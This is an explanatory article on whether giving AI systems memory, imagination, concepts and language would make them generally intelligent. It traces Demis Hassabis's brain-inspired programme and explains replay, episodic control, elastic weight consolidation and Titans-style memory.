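# Would adding memory, imagination, concepts and language to AI produce general intelligence?

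## What are general intelligence, a faculty and a brain-inspired component?

AI systems now do many things that people find very hard, yet they lack some abilities that almost every person has. For example, a model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and the next day retain nothing of the conversation in which it solved them. Would AI systems become generally intelligent if engineers gave them the missing abilities? The most common candidates are memory for events, imagination, concepts and language.

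*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this unevenness. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and scores AI systems in ten areas, each worth ten points. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got all ten points for mathematics but none for the long-term storage of new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story and sticking to a correction that a user made earlier.

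### General intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain and can be used in place of a human intelligence in nearly any kind of operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001, when Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book.

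Another co-founder of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, has done the most to tie the term to the human brain. He wrote his doctorate on memory and imagination, and he ran the laboratory (now Google DeepMind) until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses his definition of AGI as a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He chose this standard because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure that a system is fully general until it can do everything the brain can.

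Hassabis told the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that "all" includes the work of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, as well as control of the body. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew shortly before Einstein finished general relativity and see whether it finds the theory. (The cutoff is 1910 in the conversation with Manyika and 1911 in Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.) Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis answered that individual people have done these things with ordinary human brains, so they belong to the human range, and that superintelligence should mean abilities no human has, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions.

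Hendrycks and colleagues keep the same general idea but set a lower standard. They define an AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, and they deliberately leave out motor skills. A system could therefore pass their test without producing a new theory of physics, but it would fail Hassabis's. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead measures how efficiently a system picks up skills on tasks that are new to it.

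Economic definitions, which count the human work that machines can take over, can give yet another answer for the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are already AGI against several families of definition. The claim passed on task performance and failed on the tests modelled on human psychology. It remained undecided on the economic measure because data on replaced labour were lacking.

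### Faculties, and the difference between what and how

A faculty is a broad mental ability, such as memory or reasoning. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. They define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, and reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles. They deliberately describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so, which lets them assess people and machines of very different design by the same standard.

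The distinction comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of David Marr's 1982 book on vision. Marr held that understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes the device's goal, meaning what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register, for example, adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition and rule out alternatives such as multiplying the prices, regardless of how the machine works inside.

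The next level down is the algorithm and how the device represents numbers. Most cash registers use decimal digits and the method children learn at school. To add 37 and 48, they add 7 and 8 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8, giving 85. A machine that stored numbers in binary would follow different steps but print the same bill.

The lowest level is the physical realisation, which in the shop is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm using a brain and a sheet of paper.

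Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, since each leaves a wide choice at the level below. Saying that a system has memory is therefore a claim at the top level, and it implies very little about the mechanism. Someone who remembers a doctor's advice from last week and someone who looks it up in a diary both retrieve the information. The mechanism still matters because, as Marr also pointed out, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. The diary is useless if its owner wrote down the wrong thing or cannot find the page. Two systems with equal scores on an easy memory test may score differently on a hard one.

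### What makes a component brain-inspired

A component of an AI system is brain-inspired if its designers took its algorithm or structure from findings about brains or behaviour. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this approach and uses Marr's levels to identify what is worth copying. It focuses on the top two levels, which are the goals the brain achieves and the processes and representations it uses to achieve them. How living tissue carries out those processes matters much less to an engineer. This separates the approach from efforts such as the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail. Hassabis and colleagues treat resemblance to biology as a guide rather than a requirement, and say that only what works matters from an engineering point of view.

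Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard tool for recognising objects in pictures, are an example of a brain-inspired component. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which showed that some cells filter signals from the eye and others pool the results. Convolutional networks filter and pool in a similar way over successive layers. They borrow an algorithm from the brain but run on ordinary chips.

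Hassabis and colleagues use "neuroscience" in the widest sense, including psychology and studies of behaviour, so a component can be brain-inspired without direct study of the brain. Inferring an algorithm from neural recordings is also hard, and Marr advised extreme caution in doing so, particularly before one has a clear idea of what the system has to compute.

### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of many simple, connected units. A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the products, usually applies a simple transformation to the sum, and passes on the result. The weights store what the network learns in training.

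A single unit with one input, one weight and no transformation can show how training works. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 1. Suppose the correct output is 3. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the two, here (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of this error with respect to the weight, 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so the error falls as the weight rises. The training program therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the output from 1 to 1.8, and the squared error from 4 to 1.44. The program then repeats the step with more examples.

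Large networks have billions of weights in many layers. A method called backpropagation works out the slope for every weight by carrying the error backwards from the output. Knowledge is spread over all the weights, with no single weight standing for a fact, which is one reason nobody can add a new fact to a network as a separate entry.

### Learning from reward

This procedure needs a correct answer for every example. Often there is no such answer, and the only feedback is a later result, such as winning or losing a game. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for these cases. The system tries actions, receives rewards, and learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time.

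The difficulty is that a reward may come long after the move that earned it. Temporal-difference learning, one of the central methods, gets round this by comparing successive predictions. Let V(s) be the reward that the system expects from situation s onwards. After an action brings it to a new situation s′ with an immediate reward r, the system computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and it shifts V(s) a little in the direction of δ. Say a chess program rates its chance of winning at 0.5, and one move later at 0.8. There has been no reward yet. With γ set to 1, δ is 0.3, and the program raises its rating of the earlier position somewhat. Over many games the information about wins works its way back to the opening.

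Hassabis and colleagues stress that temporal-difference learning grew out of research on animals. In one kind of conditioning experiment, an animal first learns that food follows a tone, and then that the tone follows a light. The animal comes to value the light even though food never directly followed it. Temporal-difference learning produces the same effect because the tone raises the expected reward and the light comes just before that rise.

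### Language models, fixed weights and the context window

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the piece that actually followed more probable. In the second stage, post-training, engineers train the network to follow instructions and work through problems. They show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's ratings or on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematics solution is correct.

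Developers train a model and "freeze" it before they release it, as Hassabis put it at a summit in New Delhi (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). The model then stops learning, and its weights stay the same whoever uses it and whatever they tell it.

New information reaches a frozen model through its context window, the text or other input it can use at one time. During a conversation, the window holds the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies, and the model computes each new word from its weights and the contents of the window. Someone who mentions a nut allergy and then asks for a recipe will probably get one without nuts. But a new conversation starts with a new window, and unless something puts the earlier text back, the model is in the same state as before the user wrote to it. It no longer has the previous day's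 olympiad problems, though the mathematics it used to solve them remains in its weights.

Software around the model, called a harness, can put the text back. It saves notes or old conversations, searches them when a new one begins, and copies what seems relevant into the window. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, regards this as faked persistence, since the model retains nothing between sessions. That verdict may be too harsh at Marr's top level, because a system that gives a user the right answer about last week does store and retrieve information. But the difference is clear at the level of the algorithm, where the system consults a record and the model's weights stay the same. Hassabis made the same distinction when he described Google's first steps in personalisation to Kantrowitz in January 2026. He wanted a technique that changes the model over time, beyond placing a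 user's data in the context window, and he said that nobody had yet worked out how to do it.

### Three parts of the brain

Proposals for brain-inspired components keep returning to three regions, and the functions below are those that neuroscientists commonly attribute to them.

- The **neocortex**, the folded outer layer of the brain, is thought to build up general knowledge and skills slowly, over many experiences.
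- The **hippocampus**, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, is thought to record a new event after a single exposure and to help pass it on to the neocortex during sleep and rest.
- The **prefrontal cortex**, the part of the neocortex behind the forehead, is thought to work with connected areas to keep information in mind for a short time and to direct what a person does with it.

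## Who says a few known faculties are missing, and how does the argument run?

Hassabis studied one of these three regions, the hippocampus, before he co-founded DeepMind. He said on DeepMind's podcast that he chose memory and imagination for his doctorate because nobody knew how to give machines these abilities, and he hoped that findings about the brain would suggest new algorithms. In 2007 he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus struggle both to recall their past and to imagine a rich scene, as Jennifer Aaker of Stanford recounts in her introduction to a conversation with him, published by McDowell (2026).

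### The talks of 2010 to 2016

In an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), Hassabis said it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint for AGI. He already wanted to use the brain's algorithms rather than its circuits, and he thought projects that modelled the circuits in detail were at least 50 years from producing AGI. He stressed that AI lacked concepts. Programs could process an image, but there was no good algorithm for getting from the image to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is.

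DeepMind started that year. By 2014 Hassabis described its method as a combination of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience, according to the abstract in UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The company's first well-known result was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play many Atari video games from only the score and the screen pixels. 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that DeepMind was moving on to other capabilities, "like concepts and memory".

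Hassabis (2016) gave the fullest of these early lists in a February lecture at the University of Oxford. He named memory, attention, concepts, planning, navigation and imagination, and said that DeepMind had prototypes for all of them. He thought DQN needed more because it had learned what to do when it saw a given screen but did little long-term planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added planning by searching through possible continuations of the game. He considered deep learning critical but thought it would not reach full intelligence on its own.

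The Oxford list did not include language. Two months later, in a talk at MIT, Hassabis said one of DeepMind's goals for the coming year was an AI that could do everything a rat can do, according to 33rd Square's *Demis Hassabis Looks Towards General Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A rat navigates and remembers where the food was, but it does not talk. The chapter list for that talk in Class Central's *Demis Hassabis* includes memory and "grounded cognition", the idea that a thinking machine needs a rich stream of sensory and motor experience. It does not include language, concepts or imagination.

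The list of memory, imagination, concepts and language combines several statements, and language fits it least well. Hassabis's early plan was to start with an agent that sees, moves and remembers.

### The argument of the 2017 review

A review that Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues published in *Neuron* in July 2017 turns these remarks into an argument. The argument needs six steps to conclude that adding the missing faculties would produce AGI, and the review supports some of them much better than others.

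1. **The human brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible.** Hassabis and colleagues state this at the outset.
2. **The space of possible designs is vast and very few of them work, so the brain is a useful guide.** They state this as well, as a premise, and do not estimate how few.
3. **Intelligence divides into faculties that engineers can build.** They say that brains have distinct but interacting subsystems for functions such as memory, language and cognitive control. They do not show that every intelligent system must divide in the same way.
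4. **Researchers know which faculties AI lacks.** They name several areas for future work but never call the list complete.
5. **Engineers can reproduce each faculty by copying algorithms, without copying living tissue.** They defend this with past examples.
6. **A system with all the faculties would be generally intelligent.** They do not argue for this.

A single working example proves that something can be done, but not that there is only one way to do it. A lecture on the same question from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, adds that even someone who expects to learn from the brain still has to work out which lessons to take.

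How much studying the brain helps depends on how rare working designs are. A ten-digit lock, for example, has ten billion combinations. If only one opens it, a clue that fixes five of the digits cuts the search to 100,000 combinations, and without the clue the search is close to hopeless. But if one combination in a hundred opens it, random guessing will take about a hundred attempts, and the clue helps little. Hassabis and colleagues write that the space of possible designs is "likely only very sparsely populated" with working ones. That may well be right, but it is a guess, and the case for studying the brain depends on it.

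The faculties overlap more than a list suggests. Hassabis and colleagues themselves point out that imagining scenes, envisioning the future and planning by simulation all depend on the hippocampus, and Hassabis told his Oxford audience that the same structure is critical for memory and navigation. An engineer who builds separate modules for memory and imagination may be splitting what the brain does with one system. The number of missing faculties also depends on how they are divided, so a short list does not by itself mean that little work is left.

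In 2017, neuroscience had no algorithm to offer for some faculties, most clearly transfer. In an undated clip titled *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis calls transfer the key to general intelligence, and conceptual knowledge the key to transfer. He gives the example of board games, of which he has played so many that he could apply rules of thumb from them to a new one straight away. Yet the review concedes that nobody knows how people or other animals achieve this kind of high-level transfer, and that direct evidence was lacking for brain codes that represent abstract relations independently of the particular objects involved. Its most promising lead was a brain-imaging experiment, which suggested that people sorting abstract categories use a code like the one the brain uses to map physical space, but the review said this claim needed much more work.

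In the Oxford lecture, Hassabis came closest to defending the last step. He said that solving all the problems of reinforcement learning would be sufficient for human-level intelligence, and that we know this because animals and people learn that way. This reasoning is weak as it stands. People's use of reinforcement learning shows that an intelligent system can include it, but people also have a great deal else. Hassabis was, however, using the term very broadly. His ideal agent builds a model of its surroundings from incomplete observations, predicts what will happen next and uses those predictions to plan its actions. Solving all of that would already involve many of the listed faculties, so his claim is close to true by definition.

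### What engineers can take from the brain

Hassabis and colleagues describe two uses of neuroscience in AI, inspiration and validation. Researchers can base components on the brain, or they can discover that the brain already uses an algorithm they have.

Their main example of inspiration is experience replay, which Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) explain with rats in *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for general readers. As a rat runs through a maze, "place" cells in its brain become active in sequence. The same sequence appears again when the rat rests, as though the animal were going over the route. Rats perform worse later if experimenters interfere with this replay. DQN similarly stores some of its past experience and learns again offline from earlier successes and failures. This lets it learn more from each game. It also avoids learning from events in order, which can make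 training unstable because successive moments in a game are very alike.

In validation, the algorithm comes first and the evidence for it in the brain comes later. Temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions by the error δ, already existed when neuroscientists recorded signals from dopamine cells in the midbrain during conditioning experiments. If an animal predicts no reward and gets one worth 1, δ is 1. Once the animal has learned to expect the reward, δ is 0 when it arrives and −1 when it doesn't. The dopamine signals looked strikingly like these errors, which Hassabis and colleagues take as evidence that the brain uses a form of temporal-difference learning.

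A laboratory uses validation mainly to decide what to fund. In the University of Oxford lecture, Hassabis described a director whose favourite method does not yet work well, and who must decide whether to give it five more years or ten, and how many people. If the brain relies on the method, the director has a reason to persist. The review also recommends persisting, and says that redoubled effort on such a method is likely to produce results. This advice is reasonable, but a method may work in the brain because of other parts that the engineer does not have, and then more effort on that method alone will not help.

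In their conclusion, Hassabis and colleagues concede that AI researchers have rarely found a complete solution in neuroscience that they could simply re-implement. More often, neuroscience has raised good questions and provided first hints about mechanisms. Replay is an example. DQN's store of past experience, which they call "a very primitive hippocampus", copies one idea from the hippocampus, which does much more.

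The concession weakens the claim that engineers can reproduce each faculty from the brain's algorithms, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that the brain helps researchers choose what to work on. A list of faculties is useful for that purpose even if it is incomplete.

### How the list has changed

If the missing faculties were well known, the list of them should have stayed fairly stable and become shorter as engineers built them, but this has only partly happened.

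The review's section on the future has five headings, four for abilities and one for methods of analysing neural networks. None is for language. Hassabis's later lists come from interviews. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post, collects his remarks from January 2025 and from a podcast in December 2025. The December entry is based on the post writer's notes from listening. Kantrowitz published a full transcript of the January 2026 conversation at Davos in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. There is also a transcript of the Stanford conversation, which came out in June 2026.

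| Date | What Hassabis named as missing or still to be solved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Intuitive understanding of the physical world; efficient learning; transfer; imagination and planning | Hassabis and colleagues |
| January 2025 | Reasoning; hierarchical planning; long-term memory; consistent performance; inventing scientific hypotheses | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* |
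| December 2025 | Continual learning; world models; reasoning | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* |
| January 2026 | Continual learning; better memory; more efficient context windows; long-term reasoning and planning; world models | Kantrowitz |
| June 2026 | "Extra things" that the leading laboratories are working on, which he did not name when he mentioned them | McDowell |

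In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues put episodic memory, working memory and continual learning in their section on the present, as areas where neuroscience had already helped, and not under the future headings. They called catastrophic forgetting a significant challenge, but they also described a remedy called elastic weight consolidation, which slows down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. They wrote that it allowed continual learning "at large scale". Yet continual learning headed the list that Hassabis gave Kantrowitz in January 2026.

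The systems changed between 2017 and 2026. The 2017 remedy was for networks that played games. In 2026 Hassabis still thought DeepMind's best work on continual learning was in its game-playing programs, and he said it remained to be seen whether those methods would work in the messier real world. A faculty can therefore look close to solved in one kind of system and be missing again in the next.

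Imagination and an understanding of the physical world are still on the list, but are now called world models. In 2017 the authors wanted agents that learn an internal model of their environment from experience and use it to try out plans. In January 2026 Hassabis wanted much the same thing, and saw the beginnings of it in Veo, Google's video generator. He argued that a model must have some grasp of how liquids and objects behave to produce ten or twenty seconds of realistic video, though he added that its physics was not yet accurate. He expected such models to help a robot imagine many possible courses of action, and to help AI plan over years, as a student does when spending four years on a degree to get a better job.

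Hassabis no longer lists transfer, efficient learning or concepts, although concepts were central to the 2010 interview. The omissions don't show that he thinks all three are solved. He was giving short answers in conversation, and he told Kantrowitz that "general" means being able to learn new knowledge in any domain, which still requires what he used to call transfer. He has added reasoning and the ability to invent a scientific hypothesis. He has long treated the latter as a test of AGI, and it is harder to match to any one part of the brain. At the summit in New Delhi, he again picked out consistency and continual learning.

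Some of the variation is probably only in wording. According to the forum post, Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably, although a system could store every past conversation without getting better at its work. Most of the lists are also plainly examples rather than complete inventories. In January 2025 Hassabis followed his three main items by saying that current systems lacked "quite a few capabilities", and a year later he introduced his list as "things like" continual learning. The stable core is lasting memory, continued learning and planning with a model of the world. The claim that researchers know what is missing has weaker support beyond that core.

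Hassabis has also changed his starting point. In 2016 he wanted to build up from an agent with the abilities of a rat. By 2026 he was sure that large foundation models (general-purpose models, including today's LLMs, trained on huge amounts of data) would be a key component of AGI, but not whether they would be the only one. He leaned towards thinking that one or two more big ideas were needed, but allowed that scaling up existing methods might supply the missing abilities. Language, which had never been on his list, had become the base to which engineers would add the rest. He told his Stanford audience that this was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years.

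### The list of Lake and colleagues

Another well-known list appeared in 2017, the same year as the *Neuron* review. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman started from cognitive science, especially what children can do early in life. They wanted machines to have an intuitive grasp of physics and people's minds. They also wanted machines to learn quickly by building models of cause and effect, combining familiar parts into new wholes, and using earlier learning to speed up later learning.

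In one of their tests of quick learning, a person sees a single example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and then picks out new examples of it from among similar characters. People do this well, but it was hard for most AI systems at the time. A neural network trained in the ordinary way needs many examples, whereas a person may see the character as a few pen strokes in a certain arrangement and recognise the same strokes in someone else's handwriting.

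The two lists overlap on physical understanding, efficient learning and the use of internal models. Hassabis and colleagues cite Lake and colleagues on the first two, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. The lists also differ in emphasis. Lake and colleagues began with the knowledge that infants already show, such as that the world contains solid objects. Hassabis and colleagues agreed that this knowledge was important but hoped that machines could learn rich models of the world from experience, without researchers building strong assumptions into the network by hand.

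Neither list includes language as a separate item. In *MIT AGI*, a lecture on the same research programme, Tenenbaum (2018) says that models of the world should support communication, explanation, imagination, planning and thinking. On this view, a child understands something about objects and people before learning to talk about them.

Both groups took the human mind as their guide, but their lists of what AI was missing differ, most of all over memory and understanding other people. Lake and colleagues did not make memory for events a main ingredient, although it is central to Hassabis's work. Hassabis and his colleagues had no heading for understanding other people, which a system would need to teach, negotiate or notice that someone is joking.

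## Can AI systems remember events and keep learning?

The two 2017 lists differ most on memory, which covers several abilities. A person or a machine can have one of these abilities without the others.

Working memory briefly holds information while someone uses it. A cook who knows a recipe by heart can still lose count of the eggs while cracking them. Episodic memory stores particular events. People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new long-term memories, but they keep what they knew before the illness. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare LLMs to these patients in *Nested Learning*.

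General knowledge consists of facts and meanings that no longer depend on any one occasion. A tourist may remember every meal of a week in Osaka without knowing what half the dishes were. Continual learning adds knowledge or skills without losing old ones. DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, lacked this ability. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained a DQN agent on ten games in turn by the ordinary method, and it never learned to play more than one of them.

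Fixing one of these failures may not fix another. The cook needs a tally and the patient needs a diary, but neither would have helped DQN, because its problem was how its weights changed.

### Why a brain might need two learning systems

A network that has learned from many examples that birds fly may start treating robins as flightless if it then trains only on penguins. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because each training step reduces the error on penguins by changing weights that the network also uses for robins and sparrows, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. If the training mixes penguins with robins and sparrows, it also corrects errors on those birds, and the network can reach weights that work for all three.

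Mixing old examples with new ones works, but the old ones must be available when the new ones arrive. A child who sees a penguin at the zoo does not see every earlier bird again that afternoon. Complementary learning systems theory, which Hassabis and colleagues call a prominent view of animal learning, explains how a brain could solve this problem with two learning systems that work at different speeds. The hippocampus records the zoo visit at once and replays it during sleep and rest, so the neocortex can learn a little from each replay, in between its other experiences.

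Neither learner is enough on its own. A person with only the slow learner would have to burn a hand many times before avoiding the stove, while a fast learner that stored everything in shared weights would keep overwriting what it knew. The theory began partly as an attempt to explain how brains avoid the forgetting seen in artificial networks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that if a system must replay its old tasks whenever it learns a new one, the number of memories it has to store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

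### Experience replay

DQN borrowed the idea of replay for learning a single game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that the program repeats millions of times:

1. The network receives the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For every possible action it outputs Q, the total future reward it expects after taking that action.
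2. The program takes the action with the highest Q, except for a share of random moves that let it discover new tactics. All its moves are random at first, and the share falls to one in ten over the first million frames.
3. The program stores the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′ in a memory that holds the most recent million frames.
4. It draws 32 stored experiences at random. For each one it shifts Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

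Random draws also prevent a harmful feedback loop. If the network currently tends to move left, nearly all its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and training on that alone could entrench the tendency. Mixing in old experiences from the right side counteracts this. The first version of DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

Uniform random sampling is as likely to pick a dull moment of play as a decisive one. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a version of DQN that replays important experiences more often, and it outperformed the original on 41 of 49 games. The paper credits experience replay to Lin's work from 1992, which long predates DeepMind.

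DQN never uses its stored frames to choose a move, so deleting all million of them after training would not change how it plays. Replay therefore helps the network learn a skill, but it does not let the agent recall an event and act on it.

### Episodic control

In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) built an agent that acts on recalled events. Deep reinforcement learning needed tens of millions of steps, or hundreds of hours of play, to reach human level on Atari games, because each experience changed the network's weights only slightly. The episodic agent instead keeps a table of the highest total reward that has ever followed each action in each situation, so it can repeat a success after seeing it once.

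In a new situation, the agent finds the k most similar situations in its table for each action and averages their values. For example, with k = 3, if the three most similar situations in which the agent went left brought 10, 20 and 30 points, going left gets a value of 20. If the three for going right brought 5, 35 and 50, going right gets 30, so the agent goes right. On Atari games, the researchers used k = 11 and stored up to a million situations per action.

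Early in training, the agent learned faster than DQN and two other deep-learning methods on all five Atari games tested. Some of this speed came from repetition in the games, where between 10% and 60% of situations exactly matched a stored one. But the agent also quickly learned to walk towards apples in a three-dimensional maze, where fewer than 0.1% of situations had an exact match.

Network-based methods eventually overtook it on two of the Atari games and in the apple maze, because they could generalise to situations unlike any they had stored. The table also never lowers a value. A slot machine that once paid 100 coins would still be rated 100 after a thousand losses, so the basic method suits only settings with little randomness.

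These strengths and weaknesses fit the theory that a fast learner compensates for a slow one, but the agent has only the fast learner. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) objects that episodic control and its successors lack the two parallel systems that the brain appears to use to evaluate actions.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation protects old skills without storing old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, including Hassabis, took the idea from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines on its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. When experimenters erase only those spines, the mouse loses the skill. The brain seems to make the connections that matter for a skill harder to change.

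To imitate this, the training program notes the value of every weight after the network has learned task A. It writes these values as θ*_A,i, where i numbers the weights. It also estimates F_i, which measures how sharply the error on task A would rise if weight i moved. (F stands for Fisher information, and near the best solution it equals the second derivative of the error.) While the network learns task B, the program minimises

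L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The sum acts like springs that pull each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most for task A.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after task A. Task B pulls both towards 1, with an error of ½(θ_i − 1)² for each. If λ is 1, the total for one weight is ½(θ − 1)² + ½Fθ², where F is 9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The slope of this total, (θ − 1) + Fθ, is zero when θ = 1/(1 + F), so the first weight settles at 0.10 and the second at 0.91.

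The error on task B falls from 1 to about 0.41, while the estimated error on task A rises by only 0.09. Without the springs, both weights would go to 1 and the error on task A would rise by 4.55. Equally stiff springs also work poorly. With F at 9 for both weights, both would stop at 0.10, and the error on task B would fall only to 0.81. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network. When they protected all its weights equally, the network forgot less of the first task but could not learn the second properly.

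The main test used images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern, and the network learned a long series of these tasks with only a modest rise in errors. On the ten Atari games, an agent could score at most 1 point per game, for playing at human level. An agent trained the ordinary way scored less than 1 point in total, while the protected agent learned several games. The protected agent also had other aids, including a component that worked out which game it was playing and a few weights reserved for each game.

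A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again used altered digit images and found much less forgetting, with slightly poorer learning of new tasks. This supports the basic method, but only on problems far simpler than an assistant's work. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but its wider applicability unresolved. The method works best when there is a recognisable point where one task ends and another begins, and few working days have such clear divisions. It also protects well-practised skills rather than single events; the Atari agent protected a game only after 20 million frames of play.

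### How language models manage with fixed weights

LLM systems rely mostly on three other mechanisms: attention over the context window, retrieval from stored notes and periodic retraining.

Attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the network design behind most LLMs. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. If there are two earlier tokens with similarity scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Episodic control similarly looks up stored cases by similarity and averages them.

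*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes attention as an accurate short-term memory, because it keeps every token in the window without compressing it. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Attention can serve as working memory, but it can serve as episodic memory only while the event is still in the window, because the model can't attend to tokens outside it.

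Retrieval lets a model use information from outside its context window, because the harness copies stored notes into the window. It can replace episodic memory as long as the search finds the right note. Suppose a user mentions in spring that she has sold her car, and in autumn asks for ideas for a weekend trip. A search for "weekend trip" may well miss the note about the car, whereas a person would probably remember the sale without searching.

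Retraining updates a model's general knowledge by changing its weights. Developers can mix new material with old, which prevents forgetting for the same reason that mixing penguins with robins does. In terms of the brain theory, the developer's archive plays the role of the hippocampus, and the training run plays the role of sleep. But retraining happens on the developer's schedule, so an assistant cannot rely on it to avoid repeating a mistake the next day. An event that one user mentioned once is also unlikely to leave a usable trace.

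### Architectures that update their memory during use

*Titans*, from Google Research, adds a second kind of memory to attention. It is a small neural network whose weights go on changing while the model reads. The design follows an observation about people, who remember surprising events better. The memory network tries to produce the right value for each key, and the slope of its error serves as the measure of surprise. A large slope means that the input differs from what came before, and it changes the memory more. Written with M for the memory's weights, x for the input and S for surprise, the basic rule is

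S_t = ηS_{t−1} − a∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)
M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the error, a sets the size of the step, and η sets how much earlier surprise carries over. The carry-over exists because important details often follow a surprising moment without being surprising themselves. A further term lets old contents fade. Fading turned out to be useful, for when the researchers removed it from the memory module, accuracy on long texts fell from 93% to 86%.

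Behrouz and colleagues tested models with up to 760 million weights. At that size, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for an improved standard Transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model that also combined two kinds of memory. The gap was much wider in tests of finding one piece of information hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, one version of Titans found it in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on the test variant, while Mamba2, a design that compresses what it reads, found it in at most 5%. This comparison included only designs that compress their input, so it does not show that Titans beats full attention at that length.

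*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original Titans results hard to reproduce. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a similar memory module, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "training" because typically nothing carries over to a new text once the system clears the memory. On that description, such a memory extends the current session but does not accumulate experience from one job to the next.

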